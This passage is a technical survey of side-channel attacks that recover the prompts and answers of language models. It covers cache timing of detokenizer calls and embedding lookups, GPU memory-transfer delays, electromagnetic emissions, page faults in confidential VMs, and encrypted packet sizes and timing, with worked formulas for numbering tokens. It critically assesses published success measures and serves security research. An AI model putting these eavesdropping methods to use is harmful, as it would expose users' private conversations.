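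In Gao and colleagues' test of chunk sizes, accuracy fell slightly with small chunks, even though these should help the observer. The likely reason, which they also give, is that the second model was trained on prompts shuffled as a whole. It had therefore not learned to use the order of its input, and partly ordered tokens were unlike its training data. Most of their prompts were also too short to fill more than one chunk of 32 tokens. The test therefore does not show how well a model trained to use the chunk order would do. Their main experiment used chunks of 256 tokens, which usually left no chunk order to use.

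### The success rate of 99.9%

Gao and colleagues report that they successfully recovered 99.9% of the prompts. Even on the long SQuAD2 prompts, where only a third of the characters matched, the rate was between 96.4% and 100%. "Success" here refers to similarity of meaning, the measure they also used for the outputs. The model AnglE-Llama-7B turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors **a** and **b**:

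cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, and a reconstruction counts as a success if it scores above 0.77. Prompts averaged 98.0% in the results table, but the abstract has the prompt and output figures reversed.

The threshold comes from the survey of 100 people, which covered 50 sentences with scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The correlation between the score and the votes was 0.771, so the score accounts for about 59% of the variation in people's judgements. Near the threshold, only a bare majority thought that a reconstruction revealed the private content. Participants judged content and not order, so the survey provides no reason to treat a score above 0.77 as a sign of correct positions.

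The test for success is easy to pass. A second model given the answer but none of the prompt's tokens still succeeded in 95.8% of cases, compared with 99.7% with the tokens. A guess from the answer can evidently capture a prompt's topic well enough to pass. This is a real loss of privacy, but it reveals almost nothing about the order of the tokens.

### Do similarity scores register word order?

One theoretical reason to doubt it is that similarity models learn to place texts about the same things close together. In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) show that, under idealised assumptions, the best vector for a combination of two words is then roughly the sum of the words' own vectors, scaled to length 1. A sum is the same in any order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would get the same vector.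 Real models do process word order and deviate from this ideal, but Ralev and colleagues found that sentences with swapped roles stayed nearly as similar to the original as genuine matches did. Extra training on such swaps helped only partly and made the models worse at ordinary search.

Experiments on other models gave similar results. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared each of 94 sentences, such as "the lawyer saved the author", with two variants. In all four language models tested, "the author saved the lawyer" was typically closer to the original than "the author was saved by the lawyer", which has the same meaning. Human judges showed the opposite pattern. One of the models was Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, the same size as the model behind Gao and colleagues' score. However, the four models were trained only to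 predict words, whereas AnglE-Llama was also trained to compare sentences.

Such training does not guarantee sensitivity to order. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, shuffled the words of one sentence in each pair and gave the pairs to models trained to rate similarity. The correlation with human ratings of the intact pairs fell only from 89.7% to 87.8%, and swapping two nouns lowered it only to 88.9%. These models were small by today's standards, and more recent ones do better. Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, tested 29 models and found that a true paraphrase scored higher than a sentence with swapped roles in 79% of cases.

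However, a fixed threshold can accept a reversed sentence even when the model correctly ranks it below a paraphrase. If the paraphrase scores 0.95 and the reversed sentence 0.90, both count as successes at a threshold of 0.77. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) documents this problem in a working system that used a threshold of 0.60 to catch changes in the meaning of instructions. The system missed all 56 harmful edits, including a change from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", which scored 0.96. The lowest score was 0.83, so a threshold of 0.77 would also have missed them all. These edits changed words rather than their order, and scores from different models are not strictly comparable, but swapping two names is a similarly small change to the text.

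None of these studies tested AnglE-Llama on reordered prompts. The closest evidence comes from Gao and colleagues' unrepaired token lists, which averaged 66.1% and passed the threshold in only 29.3% of cases. The score therefore penalises jumbled tokens, although some of the penalty must be for missing tokens, spurious ones and words broken into pieces. The second model removes these signs of disorder by writing fluent sentences, so its ordering errors are more likely to resemble "B chased A" than a jumble. A similarity score is least likely to catch that kind of error.

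## Other hardware signals that mark each generation step

At each decode step, the model looks up a row of the embedding table, runs through all its layers, scores every vocabulary entry and picks one, and other software then converts the chosen entry's number into text. These operations use different parts of the machine, so an observer who cannot see the embedding table may still be able to time the steps from other signals. Researchers have done this using shared program code, electromagnetic emissions and the memory management of virtual machines. Memory transfers to a graphics processor give a coarser signal, which shows how long generation lasts but not the individual steps.

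### The call that turns a token into text

A server normally calls the detokenizer as soon as the model produces a token, so that the user can read along. The detokenizer runs on the main processor even when the whole model, including its embedding table, sits on a graphics card, which is why Weiss and colleagues targeted it.

The position signal is the Flush+Reload measurement of the detokenizer's shared code. That code is the same for every token, so an attacker has to use the table that lists the tokens' text to learn which token was generated. Each program has its own copy of this table, so the attacker can only measure it with Prime+Probe, which is less precise.

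An observer therefore needs less access to learn positions than to learn values. The position signal depends only on the shared code, and the observer can in principle detect it from any core, because all cores share the third-level cache. Learning values also requires running on the same core and sending the model prompts beforehand. The observer may have to repeat these prompts after the software restarts, because a restart can change the table's place in memory.

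The signal also avoids two complications of embedding lookups. The tokenizer handles the prompt in the opposite direction, from text to numbers, so the calls normally come only from the answer and the observer does not have to find where the prompt ends. The last token is missing from the embedding lookups, but it also causes a call if the software displays it. This matters when an answer stops at a length limit and its last token is an ordinary word.

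### How missed tokens affect the numbering

To test the detector, Weiss and colleagues simulated 1.2 million detokenizer calls at random intervals of 10 to 30 ms. The observer detected 97.66% of them and recorded no spurious tokens. If the intervals averaged 20 ms, the test lasted 6 hours and 40 minutes.

A miss rate of 2.34% sounds low, but each miss makes the numbers of all later tokens too low by one. If the observer misses each token independently with probability *m*, then for *n* tokens

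expected misses = *n* × *m*

chance of no miss = (1 − *m*)ⁿ

Weiss and colleagues reconstruct text in segments of 32 tokens. The expected number of misses per segment is 32 × 0.0234 ≈ 0.75. An observer who simply counted would miss nothing and get the right total in 0.9766³² ≈ 47% of segments, would be one token short in 36%, and would be two or more short in 17%.

| Answer length in tokens | Expected misses | Chance of no miss | Detected tokens with the right number |
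|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.75 | 47% | 71% |
| 100 | 2.3 | 9% | 39% |
| 165 | 3.9 | 2% | 25% |
| 500 | 11.7 | under 0.001% | 9% |

The last column is higher than the one before it because a miss near the end of an answer makes only the few numbers after it wrong.

Without spurious tokens, the count can only be too low, which makes it easy to correct on average. An answer of 1,000 tokens produces about 977 detections, and dividing that count by 0.9766 estimates the true length with a standard deviation of about five tokens. This correction doesn't show where the missing tokens belong.

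The gaps between detections can reveal a missed call. In the simulated test, a miss merges two intervals into one of 20 to 60 ms. If the intervals were uniformly distributed, seven out of eight isolated misses would leave a gap of more than 30 ms, longer than any single interval. Real decode steps are more regular than these random intervals, so the search for double-length gaps that Gao and colleagues apply to embedding lookups should find nearly all isolated misses. Weiss and colleagues use only the order of the measurements in their reconstruction, not the gaps.

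The calculation may be too optimistic. Misses may not be independent, because the operating system could briefly suspend the observer's program and make it miss several tokens in a row. The calls were also simulated, and a running model might disturb the caches more than the test program did.

### From ordered measurements to text

Weiss and colleagues sort the vocabulary into 64 groups of tokens with similar cache patterns, because a single cache measurement almost never identifies a token. They then replace each measurement with the symbol of the closest group, and this assignment is correct about 75% of the time. One of 64 symbols provides at most 6 bits of information, but identifying a token takes about 15 bits for a vocabulary of 32,000 and 17 bits for one of 128,000.

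Each symbol stands for a group of many tokens, and only the neighbouring symbols help to choose among them, so the order of the measurements is essential. A language model learns to translate sequences of symbols into text, much as it would translate between languages. It reconstructs the first 32 tokens from their symbols alone, and a second model reconstructs each later segment with the previous segment as context.

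The tests covered two target models, two computers and two software libraries. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged whether each reconstruction succeeded. The table gives the success rates, averaged over the computers and libraries. Of the two target models, Phi-3-mini has the smaller vocabulary.

| Type of text | First 32 tokens, Phi-3-mini | First 32 tokens, Llama 3 | Whole answer, Phi-3-mini | Whole answer, Llama 3 |
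|---|---|---|---|---|
| General conversation | 58% | 38% | 86% | 69% |
| Medical advice | 71% | 47% | 92% | 75% |
| Program code | 87% | 69% | 91% | 73% |

Llama 3 does worse throughout, as would be expected if four times as many tokens share the same 64 cache sets. Whole answers score higher than their openings, partly because later segments come with context and probably also because the judge has more to recognise in a longer text.

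The judge was lenient. The paper describes success as equivalence of meaning, but for conversations its instructions required the judge to decide only whether the reconstruction at least partially "captures the same topic, intent, structure, style, or key points". The judge counted a reconstruction about cyanobacteria and fungi as a success, although the original sentence was about the symptoms shared by fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome.

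Exact matches are better evidence of position because every token must be in the right place. With Phi-3-mini as the target, 18% of conversation openings in the most successful setting exactly matched the original. For medical advice, the figure reached 36%.

None of these results include position errors. Weiss and colleagues recorded each token's conversion 50 times and then matched the recordings to existing texts, so every token had exactly one measurement. The results show how well the method recovers values when the observer misses no tokens and records no spurious ones.

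### Added errors and a live agent

Weiss and colleagues examined position errors separately. They altered each symbol in a sequence with probability *p*, either deleting it, inserting an extra one or replacing it with another, with equal probability. Deletions correspond to missed tokens and insertions to spurious ones, while replacements change only the value. At *p* = 0.15, about 30% of conversation openings still counted as successes, compared with 58% without added errors. About 10% were very close to the original in meaning.

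For 32 tokens, *p* = 0.15 means an average of 1.6 deletions, 1.6 insertions and 1.6 replacements. That is more than four times the number of position errors expected from the detection test. The language model was also trained only on error-free sequences. Training on simulated errors, as Gao and colleagues did, might make this method more robust too.

The method did less well on a live system than its detection rate suggests. Weiss and colleagues applied all of it to OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that can manage files and other personal tasks on the user's own computer. The agent used Phi-3-mini and received 25,000 prompts. The success rate for the openings of answers was 30.12%, compared with 61.55% in the corresponding controlled test. They attribute the drop to variable timing and imperfect alignment of the measurements. A smaller training set may also explain some of it, because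 the controlled test had about 287,000 training texts, far more than the live test could supply.

The drop is about as large as the one at *p* = 0.15, but this does not mean the observer got 15% of the positions wrong. A measurement that starts slightly too early or too late can keep its place in the sequence and still point to the wrong group of tokens. The live test scored only first segments, so it does not show how position errors build up over a long answer. If the observer misses a token in the first segment, every later segment begins one token too late.

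Newer hardware also makes the values harder to read. On a 13th-generation Intel processor, the success rate on conversation openings was 38% for Phi-3-mini and 32% for Llama 3, compared with 58–62% and 40–45% on two older machines running the same software. Weiss and colleagues attribute this to speculative loading by the processor, which disturbs the cache.

### Watching only part of the vocabulary

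An observer who can see the embedding table can choose which rows to check. In *Spill The Beans*, Adiletta and Sunar (2025) apply Flush+Reload to selected rows. A large model reads so much data at each step that it soon evicts an embedding row from the cache. The more rows the observer checks, the more likely it is that a row has been evicted before the observer reaches it. Checking a short list of tokens reduces these misses, but tokens not on the list go undetected.

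The method works best on text with few possible tokens, such as an API key, the secret string a program uses to identify itself to an online service. Adiletta and Sunar recovered as much as 80–90% of a key from a single recording, but at most 40% of ordinary English text. The order of the detections is especially useful for a key because its characters are random, so context cannot help to put them in order.

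Each detection reveals a token's value and the time of its step, so the detected tokens come in the right order, but counting them does not give their positions in the text. If the observer detects 40% of the tokens, the hundredth token will be counted as about number 40. The time between detections could in principle correct this by showing how many tokens were missed. With the 8% variation in step duration assumed earlier, the risk of miscounting reaches 5% only after about nine misses in a row. At a detection rate of 40%, only 0.6⁹, or 1%, of detections would be followed by a run that long if misses are independent. Real text is less favourable, because words missing from the list may cluster in a passage full of specialist terms.

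Adiletta and Sunar also report that repeated runs with the same prompt allow full recovery of the output, presumably because different tokens are missed each time. This requires the model to give the same output in every run, which services that sample tokens at random do not guarantee.

The observer must run on the same machine and share the memory that holds the model. In these experiments the model ran on a graphics card. Adiletta and Sunar suspect that the embedding table was still visible because Nvidia's software lets the main processor and the graphics card share memory. Weiss and colleagues describe this as a non-default configuration, which would make the signal less widely available than detokenizer calls.

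### Estimating length from memory transfers

An observer can estimate how many tokens a model has processed on a graphics processor that several customers share, without detecting any token individually. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studied Nvidia's GH200, which combines a main processor and a graphics processor in one module. When the graphics processor repeatedly reads data from the main processor's memory, the driver software that manages the graphics processor moves the data closer to it.

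The same driver serves all customers, even when Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each a separate part of the graphics processor. When one customer's program starts a computation or allocates memory, another customer's data transfer may have to wait. An observer can repeatedly trigger transfers of its own data and record the delays.

In recordings of Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, Nazaraliyev and colleagues could distinguish the launch of the program, prefill, decoding and a characteristic pattern at the end. About 16,000 samples a second is enough in principle to resolve individual decode steps, but they estimate the number of tokens only from the time at which the final pattern begins. This pattern appears later in longer generations, and a straight line fitted to earlier recordings converts its start time into a token count.

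The estimates were off by 4.6 tokens on average, and the line explained 92% of the variation in length. The method estimates the combined length of the prompt and answer, although the abstract describes it as estimating prompt length. Generating the answer takes most of the time, so a request with a long prompt and a short answer can finish much sooner than one with the same total length but a longer answer. The line is valid only if new requests have a similar mix of prompt and answer to the ones used to fit it.

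The experiment used only 20 prompts. If the errors were roughly normally distributed, the two accuracy figures imply that the lengths had a standard deviation of only about 20 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about answers of several hundred tokens. Nazaraliyev and colleagues held out a fifth of the recordings for testing, but these apparently came from the same prompts as the rest, so errors on new prompts could be larger.

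The method also requires the observer to know which model is running and the server to handle one request at a time. An observer could use the same kind of signal to tell 20 models apart with about 94% accuracy. The recordings include the program's launch and shutdown, so a server that keeps its model loaded between requests might not produce the pattern that marks the end.

The transfers reveal no token values. Nvidia told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it does not consider the finding a security issue, because the leakage is coarse and customers who don't trust each other do not share the connection between the processors. The researchers respond that their method does not depend on sharing that connection.

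### Electromagnetic emissions from a small computer

An observer who can get close to a device does not need to run software on it, because processors emit weak electromagnetic fields that change with the computation. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, recorded these fields with a probe close to the processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, inexpensive computer, while it ran the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model.

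The decode steps are visible to the naked eye. One recording shows a long block of activity for prefill, followed by four similar blocks for decode steps, so the model produced five output tokens, one from prefill and one from each decode step. At a higher resolution, the recording of a single step shows the embedding lookup, the model's 16 layers and then the output layer, which computes a score for every vocabulary entry.

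The output layer alone takes about 22.5 ms at the fixed clock speed used in the experiments. An observer should be less likely to miss a block of this length than a single memory access, and can count the blocks even if their durations vary. However, the recording only illustrates the possibility, and Alhalawani and colleagues did not measure how often such a count would be right.

Their main experiments recovered token values at a position fixed in advance. Every answer consisted of a set first word and a keyword as the second token, and a signal from the Raspberry Pi itself helped them cut the recording at the right point. They suggest that an observer without this signal could find the repeating blocks by pattern matching. Changes in the processor's clock speed would make this harder.

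Once the position was known, the keyword could be identified among 50 possibilities from the output layer's emissions in 97.2% of cases. A second version, which chose from all 128,256 vocabulary entries, was right 94.3% of the time for words in its training data, which had about 2,000 recordings of each. For new words, the correct token was among the first 100 guesses in 67% of cases but almost never among the first five. The generation steps are therefore visible in the recording whatever the text, but identifying the exact tokens depends on many training recordings of each word.

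### Page faults in a confidential virtual machine

The operator of a machine can obtain step marks that do not depend on timing. Cloud providers offer confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the provider cannot read it. The provider still manages the memory and can temporarily block access to a page, a section of memory that is typically 4 kilobytes. When the virtual machine next tries to use the page, a page fault interrupts it, and the provider learns which page it needed.

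In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) used page faults to follow a language model inside a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX. The model ran on PowerInfer, which saves time by skipping calculations that don't affect the result. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units called neurons. Many are inactive for a given token, and PowerInfer does not read their parts of the model file. The pages it does read therefore depend on the token and reveal its value. PowerInfer also uses certain pages of program code for every token, and faults on those pages mark where one token ends and the next begins.

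These marks also preserve the order of the prompt, which cache measurements of embedding lookups lose. PowerInfer processes the prompt as a group, but at one point in each layer it goes through the tokens one by one. The provider can stop the program between tokens and make every processor core wait until all of them have finished with the current one. Parallel prefill therefore hides the order only from observers who cannot pause the program.

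For a prompt of *n* tokens and an answer of *T* tokens, the provider obtains *n* + *T* − 1 separate records. The last output token has no record, as with embedding lookups.

Jo and colleagues identify each token by comparing its record with the pattern that each vocabulary entry would produce, starting with the tokens most likely to follow the text recovered so far. Records from only 100 neurons were enough for BLEU scores above 0.95 on five models and five sets of prompts. BLEU measures how many short runs of tokens two texts share, with a maximum of 1. Misplaced tokens break up these runs, so BLEU is better evidence of correct order than a measure of similarity in meaning would be.

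Mistakes in the values do not shift the positions. In one example with 40 monitored neurons, the reconstruction turned "19 April 1984" into "19 April 2001" but recovered the rest of the question and answer correctly. The monitoring slowed the model by 3.7% to 7.2%. In a detailed measurement of one model, waiting at the boundaries between tokens took only about 1% of total processor time.

The required conditions are restrictive. The provider must be willing to spy on its customer, know the underlying model and have a copy of its weights. The model must run at least partly on the main processor, with software that skips inactive neurons. When the more active half of the neurons moved to a graphics card, where the provider could not monitor them, the output of three of the five models remained fully readable, but the BLEU score for another fell to 0.03 even with 400 monitored neurons. The faults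 on program code do not depend on which neurons the provider can monitor, so they might still mark the tokens even then.

A malicious provider can also read the prompt before generation starts. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (*TDXRay*) observed the tokenizer's memory accesses as it split the prompt into tokens. Their reconstructed prompts were on average 91.5% similar to the originals for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. This signal needs no decode steps, so it works even if the model never answers the request.

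### The signals compared

Spurious and missed tokens have been measured directly only for detokenizer calls, so the results in the last column are not comparable with one another.

| Signal | Position information | Value information | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenizer calls (Weiss and colleagues) | Time and order of each output token | Weak for a single token; context supplies the rest | Shared program code; for values also the same core and earlier access to the server | 97.66% of simulated calls detected; 30% of openings recovered on a live agent |
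| Selected embedding rows (Adiletta and Sunar) | Time and order of the detected tokens | Exact for tokens on the list | Same machine; model memory visible to the observer | Up to 80–90% of an API key and 40% of English text |
| Delays in memory transfers (Nazaraliyev and colleagues) | Phases and total length, no individual tokens | None | Shared GH200 module; known model; one request at a time | Average error of 4.6 tokens on 20 prompts |
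| Electromagnetic emissions (Alhalawani and colleagues) | Visible block for each decode step | Strong for words recorded beforehand | Probe next to the processor; model on the main processor | Five tokens countable in one recording; 97.2% of keywords identified among 50 |
| Page faults (Jo and colleagues) | Boundaries and order of prompt and output tokens | Nearly complete | Control of the host machine; known model weights; software that skips inactive neurons | BLEU above 0.95 with 100 monitored neurons |

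## From encrypted packets to token positions

The signals described so far require a program on the same machine, control of that machine, or a probe next to its processor. A network observer sees only the encrypted packets that carry the answer to the user. This observer can still sometimes number tokens more easily, because some services send each token in a separate packet.

### What the observer records

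The observer records the times, sizes and directions of packets, but only those sent from the service to the user matter here, starting with the first one that contains text. *MINT* (Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues, 2026) studied unencrypted traffic from the team's own server to learn what a conversation looks like. It begins with a connection handshake and the upload of the prompt, followed by a quiet period while the server processes the prompt, and then the response. The team saw the same structure in encrypted traffic from commercial services.

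In many of Nguyen and colleagues' recordings, a 24-byte control packet came before the text. An observer could easily mistake this packet for the first token and number every real token one too high.

Missed tokens are less of a problem here than in cache measurements. Internet protocols for reliable delivery resend lost packets, so every part of the answer eventually passes an observer on the path. The observer could count a repeated packet as a spurious token, but TCP, the most common of these protocols, numbers the data in an unencrypted header, which exposes the repetition. The newer protocol QUIC encrypts its packet numbers, so they don't expose repetition to the observer.

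### One token per packet

If each packet carries exactly one token, the 50th packet of the response contains token 50. The observer does not need to estimate the decode step, and a slow step or a network delay changes a packet's arrival time but not its number.

Several large services worked this way when Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, examined them. The researchers used the packets' order for the token positions and their sizes for the tokens' lengths in characters. Some services sent only the newest token in each message, so subtracting the fixed overhead from the message size gave its length. Others repeated the whole answer so far in each message. In that case the length ℓ of token *i* is the difference between two consecutive message sizes:

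ℓᵢ = |*m*ᵢ| − |*m*ᵢ₋₁|

The sentence "I need more details about your rash." produces the token lengths 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1, since most tokens include the space before the word. Many sentences fit such a sequence. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues point out that "She has a ___ and a ___" can be completed grammatically in at least 795,600 ways when the missing nouns have four and five letters.

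They trained two language models to translate token lengths into text. A token of length 1 is almost always a punctuation mark, so they could divide the sequence into approximate sentences. One model reconstructed the opening, and the other reconstructed the sentences after it. They trained the models on GPT-4's answers to general questions, so the models also learned the phrases GPT-4 often uses.

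In a test on 10,000 answers, 27% of the reconstructed first segments were very close to the original, and 53% at least captured the topic. The paper's abstract gives these figures as shares of all responses, but in the evaluation they are shares of first segments. As in Gao and colleagues' work, a survey of 100 people was used to set the threshold for success, which this time was a similarity score of 0.5.

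In one of the successes, a sentence about alcohol's harmful effect on "liver function" became one about "sleep patterns". The wrong words have the same lengths as the right ones and are in the same positions. An observer can therefore infer every position and length correctly and still get the meaning wrong.

These results describe the services as they were in early 2024. According to McDonald and Bar Or, OpenAI, Microsoft and the network company Cloudflare have since added random padding to hide token lengths. Padding changes a packet's size but not its place in the sequence, so it does not hide token positions when each token has its own packet.

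### How tokens and packets diverge

Some of the 15 services that Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues surveyed sent tokens in pairs or larger groups rather than one at a time. In 2025, McDonald and Bar Or estimated how many tokens each streaming message contained for 28 models. The estimate was about one for 21 of them, 2.2 for Amazon's Nova Lite, 4.4 for two Qwen models from Alibaba, 6.0 for Claude 3 Haiku, 17.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 55 for two versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash.

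Message numbers may not match token positions even when a service is estimated to send one token per message. McDonald and Bar Or divided the amount of text by an average of 4.52 characters per token and rounded any result within 0.25 of one to one. A service that averaged 1.2 tokens per message would therefore appear in their table as 1.0, although its 100th message would contain roughly token 120.

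Bouazizi (2026) reports more recent measurements in *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G*, a study for 3GPP, which sets standards for mobile networks. Bouazizi distinguishes between tokens, chunks and packets. A service's interface delivers its output in chunks, and a packet may carry a whole chunk or part of one. Chunks contained about 3.27 output tokens on average, so an observer who could count chunks might estimate that the 50th ends at about token 164. The error depends on how much chunk sizes vary. If they varied independently with an assumed standard deviation of 1.5 tokens, the typical error after 50 chunks would be 1.5 × √50, or about 11 tokens.

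Chunks are hard to count in encrypted traffic because packets do not directly show where one chunk ends and the next begins. A large chunk may need several packets, and several small chunks may arrive in one. McDonald and Bar Or avoided part of this problem by using the lengths of TLS records, the encrypted units inside the packets. These lengths remain visible when TLS runs over TCP. Records stay intact when packets are split or merged in transit, but an observer still cannot tell from them how the service grouped the tokens before encrypting them.

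Buffering also distorts the timing. In Bouazizi's remote tests, the median gap between two chunks was only 0.116 ms, far too short for a large model's decode step. At least half of the gaps must therefore mostly reflect buffering and network travel rather than generation time. Engineers who measure the speed of their own servers face the same problem. Tokens delivered in the same streaming event share a timestamp, so the measured delay between them is zero, however long the model took to generate them (*ECO*, 2026).

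Nguyen and colleagues captured streams from ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.5 between April and June 2026. They note that providers do not disclose how they group tokens into packets. For streamed text, the median interval between bursts of packets was 10 ms. If the intervals were regular, one token per burst would mean 100 tokens a second, and 3.27 tokens per burst would mean about 330. But the intervals were highly irregular, so the median does not give a reliable average speed. The recordings provide detailed packet timing but do not establish which tokens the packets contain.

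The recording equipment adds errors of its own. Network cards can merge incoming packets before the capture software records them, so several packets appear as one large one. Nguyen and colleagues found distorted sizes or times in 11.5% of the packets they captured on the user's side. Switching off the merging removed the oversized packets but not the timing errors.

### Network jitter

A packet's travel time consists of a typical delay, or latency, and a random part called jitter. Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Have Rhythm*, write the arrival time *a*ᵢ as

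*a*ᵢ = *t*ᵢ + *l* + *ε*ᵢ

where *t*ᵢ is the time at which the model produced the token, *l* the latency and *ε*ᵢ the jitter. If every packet carries one token and leaves at once, the gap between two packets is

*a*ᵢ₊₁ − *a*ᵢ = (*t*ᵢ₊₁ − *t*ᵢ) + (*ε*ᵢ₊₁ − *ε*ᵢ)

Latency cancels out of the gap between two packets, so a distant server does not by itself make the rhythm harder to detect. The jitter of both packets remains. If jitter is independent from packet to packet, with standard deviation *σ*, the error in the gap has standard deviation *σ* × √2.

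Bouazizi's simulations set jitter to 5 ms for a 5G connection in a city, 10 ms for good Wi-Fi and 30 ms for weak mobile coverage. The corresponding errors in a single gap are about 7, 14 and 42 ms. With decode steps of 20 ms, an observer could often recognise a doubled gap on the 5G connection, would make many mistakes on the Wi-Fi and could learn little from single gaps on the weak mobile connection.

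Jitter does not build up over the answer, however. Adding up the gaps from the first packet to packet *n* gives

*a*ₙ − *a*₁ = (*t*ₙ − *t*₁) + (*ε*ₙ − *ε*₁)

All the jitter in between cancels out, so after 500 tokens the error in the elapsed time is still about 7 ms on the city connection. Variation in the decode steps does build up, and an observer on the network faces both kinds of error. Congestion can also delay many packets in a row, which amounts to a change in latency and does not average out as easily.

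Nguyen and colleagues report that burst timing is consistent across Ethernet, Wi-Fi and 5G. On the wireless connections, however, their method could separate only bursts more than about a second apart, and the access network distorted the timing at shorter intervals. A one-second gap would span 50 decode steps of 20 ms, so their finding does not show that individual decode steps remain visible on all three.

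### Counting the tokens in each packet

When packets contain different numbers of tokens, their sizes can help to recover the token positions. Carlini and Nasr (2024) discovered this in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* while trying to tell from packet timing which of two known requests a user had sent. One request was for the first 50 numbers in order, and the other was for 50 random numbers. The method worked well on OpenAI's models but was only 60% accurate on Claude 3 Opus, where guessing would have been 50% accurate.

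The reason was that Anthropic's server occasionally put several tokens into one packet, so two recordings of the same answer no longer lined up. If the server merged tokens 10 and 11 in one recording but not in the other, the 11th packet contained token 12 in the first and token 11 in the second, and every later comparison was also off by one. A merged packet has the same effect on the count as a missed token.

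Each token came in its own wrapper of about 150 bytes, however. The wrapper contains labels that tell the user's software what kind of data it is receiving. Since a token's text is usually only a few characters long, packets with one, two and three tokens formed clearly separate groups of sizes. Carlini and Nasr fitted a bell curve to each group and assigned every packet of size *s* to the curve that made this size most probable:

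*c*(*s*) = the value of *i* that maximises Pr(*s* | *μ*ᵢ, *σ*ᵢ)

Here *i* is the number of tokens, and *μ*ᵢ and *σ*ᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the sizes in that group. Adding up the counts gives the positions. If the first *k* packets contain

*N*ₖ = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₖ

tokens, packet *k* carries tokens *N*ₖ₋₁ + 1 to *N*ₖ. The observer can also divide the delay before a packet by the number of tokens in it to estimate the inter-token delay:

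*d*ₖ = (*a*ₖ − *a*ₖ₋₁) / *c*ₖ

In the following example, the model produces a token every 20 ms, and a packet leaves as soon as its last token is ready. The four packets carry 1, 3, 1 and 2 tokens.

| Packet | Arrival (ms) | Size (bytes) | Tokens in the packet | Token positions | Inter-packet delay (ms) | Delay per token (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 152 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| 2 | 60 | 455 | 3 | 2–4 | 60 | 20 |
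| 3 | 80 | 149 | 1 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 120 | 303 | 2 | 6–7 | 40 | 20 |

An observer who assumed each packet carried one token would count four tokens instead of seven and would think the model's speed changed by a factor of three. The observer can correct both mistakes by using the packet sizes.

An observer who already knew the decode step could get the same result here without the sizes, because gaps of 60, 20 and 40 ms correspond to 3, 1 and 2 steps. But if the network delays the second packet by 15 ms, the gaps become 75, 5 and 40 ms, or 3.75, 0.25 and 2 steps. Rounding to whole numbers then puts four tokens in the second packet and none in the third. The total is still seven, because the delay lengthens one gap and shortens the next by the same amount, but token 5 is assigned to the wrong packet. The sizes give the right counts even when the packet is late.

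The correction recovers token positions more completely than token times. Tokens 2, 3 and 4 arrive together, and dividing the 60 ms delay by three spaces them evenly, but the recording would look the same if token 3 took 30 ms and tokens 2 and 4 took 15 ms each. Dividing the delay also makes little sense if the model produced all three tokens in a single step, as it can with speculative decoding.

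With the corrected timing, Carlini and Nasr told the two requests apart in 100% of cases. The improvement from 60% is strong evidence that misalignment had hidden most of the timing signal, though the number of tokens in each packet may also have provided some information. They did not report how often the estimated counts were right. A classifier choosing between only two requests could still work despite occasional count errors that would make the token positions in a long answer wrong.

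The correction also depends on the message format. If a service put several tokens into one shared wrapper, each extra token would add only its own few characters, and two short tokens could look the same as one long token. Random padding could also blur the groups. Bouazizi measured 398 to 440 bytes per output token in streamed answers, including all labels and framing. At that average, a whole answer of 100,000 bytes would contain between 227 and 251 tokens, ignoring any fixed overhead. To count the tokens in a particular packet, an observer would also need to know whether each token had its own wrapper, which the average does not show.

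In *Wiretapping LLMs*, Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) used packet timing and sizes to recover the sizes of individual tokens and to determine whether the server had produced each one with an optimisation such as speculative decoding. From this information they predicted private attributes in medical and financial applications, with 71–92% accuracy on a service that ran the open-source software vLLM and 50–90% accuracy on ChatGPT. These figures are for the final predictions and don't measure how reliably the method assigns tokens to packets.

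### Timing and size in topic classification

McDonald and Bar Or's *Whisper Leak* study allows a comparison of how much timing and size each reveal. The task was to recognise whether a user had asked about the legality of money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or wrote 100 versions of this question with the help of a language model and sent each one 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. Small random changes in spacing made every request unique, so the services could not reuse stored results.

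For each answer, they recorded the sizes of the encrypted records and the time between them. They then trained three kinds of classifier on sizes, times or both. The first, LightGBM, combines many decision trees. The second, an LSTM, is a neural network that reads a sequence step by step. The third was a version of the language model BERT, which received each size and time as a symbol from a set of 50. They tested the classifiers on versions of the question that were not in the training data.

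The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are about the topic, and recall is the share of answers about the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and McDonald and Bar Or give 50% as the score for random guessing. The table shows the best classifier's score in each case.

| Target model | Estimated tokens per message | Timing alone | Size alone | Both |
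|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.0 | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 (from DeepSeek) | 1.0 | 65% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini (from OpenAI) | 1.0 | 77% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 Plus | 4.4 | 67% | 99% | 99% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 80% | 80% | 91% |
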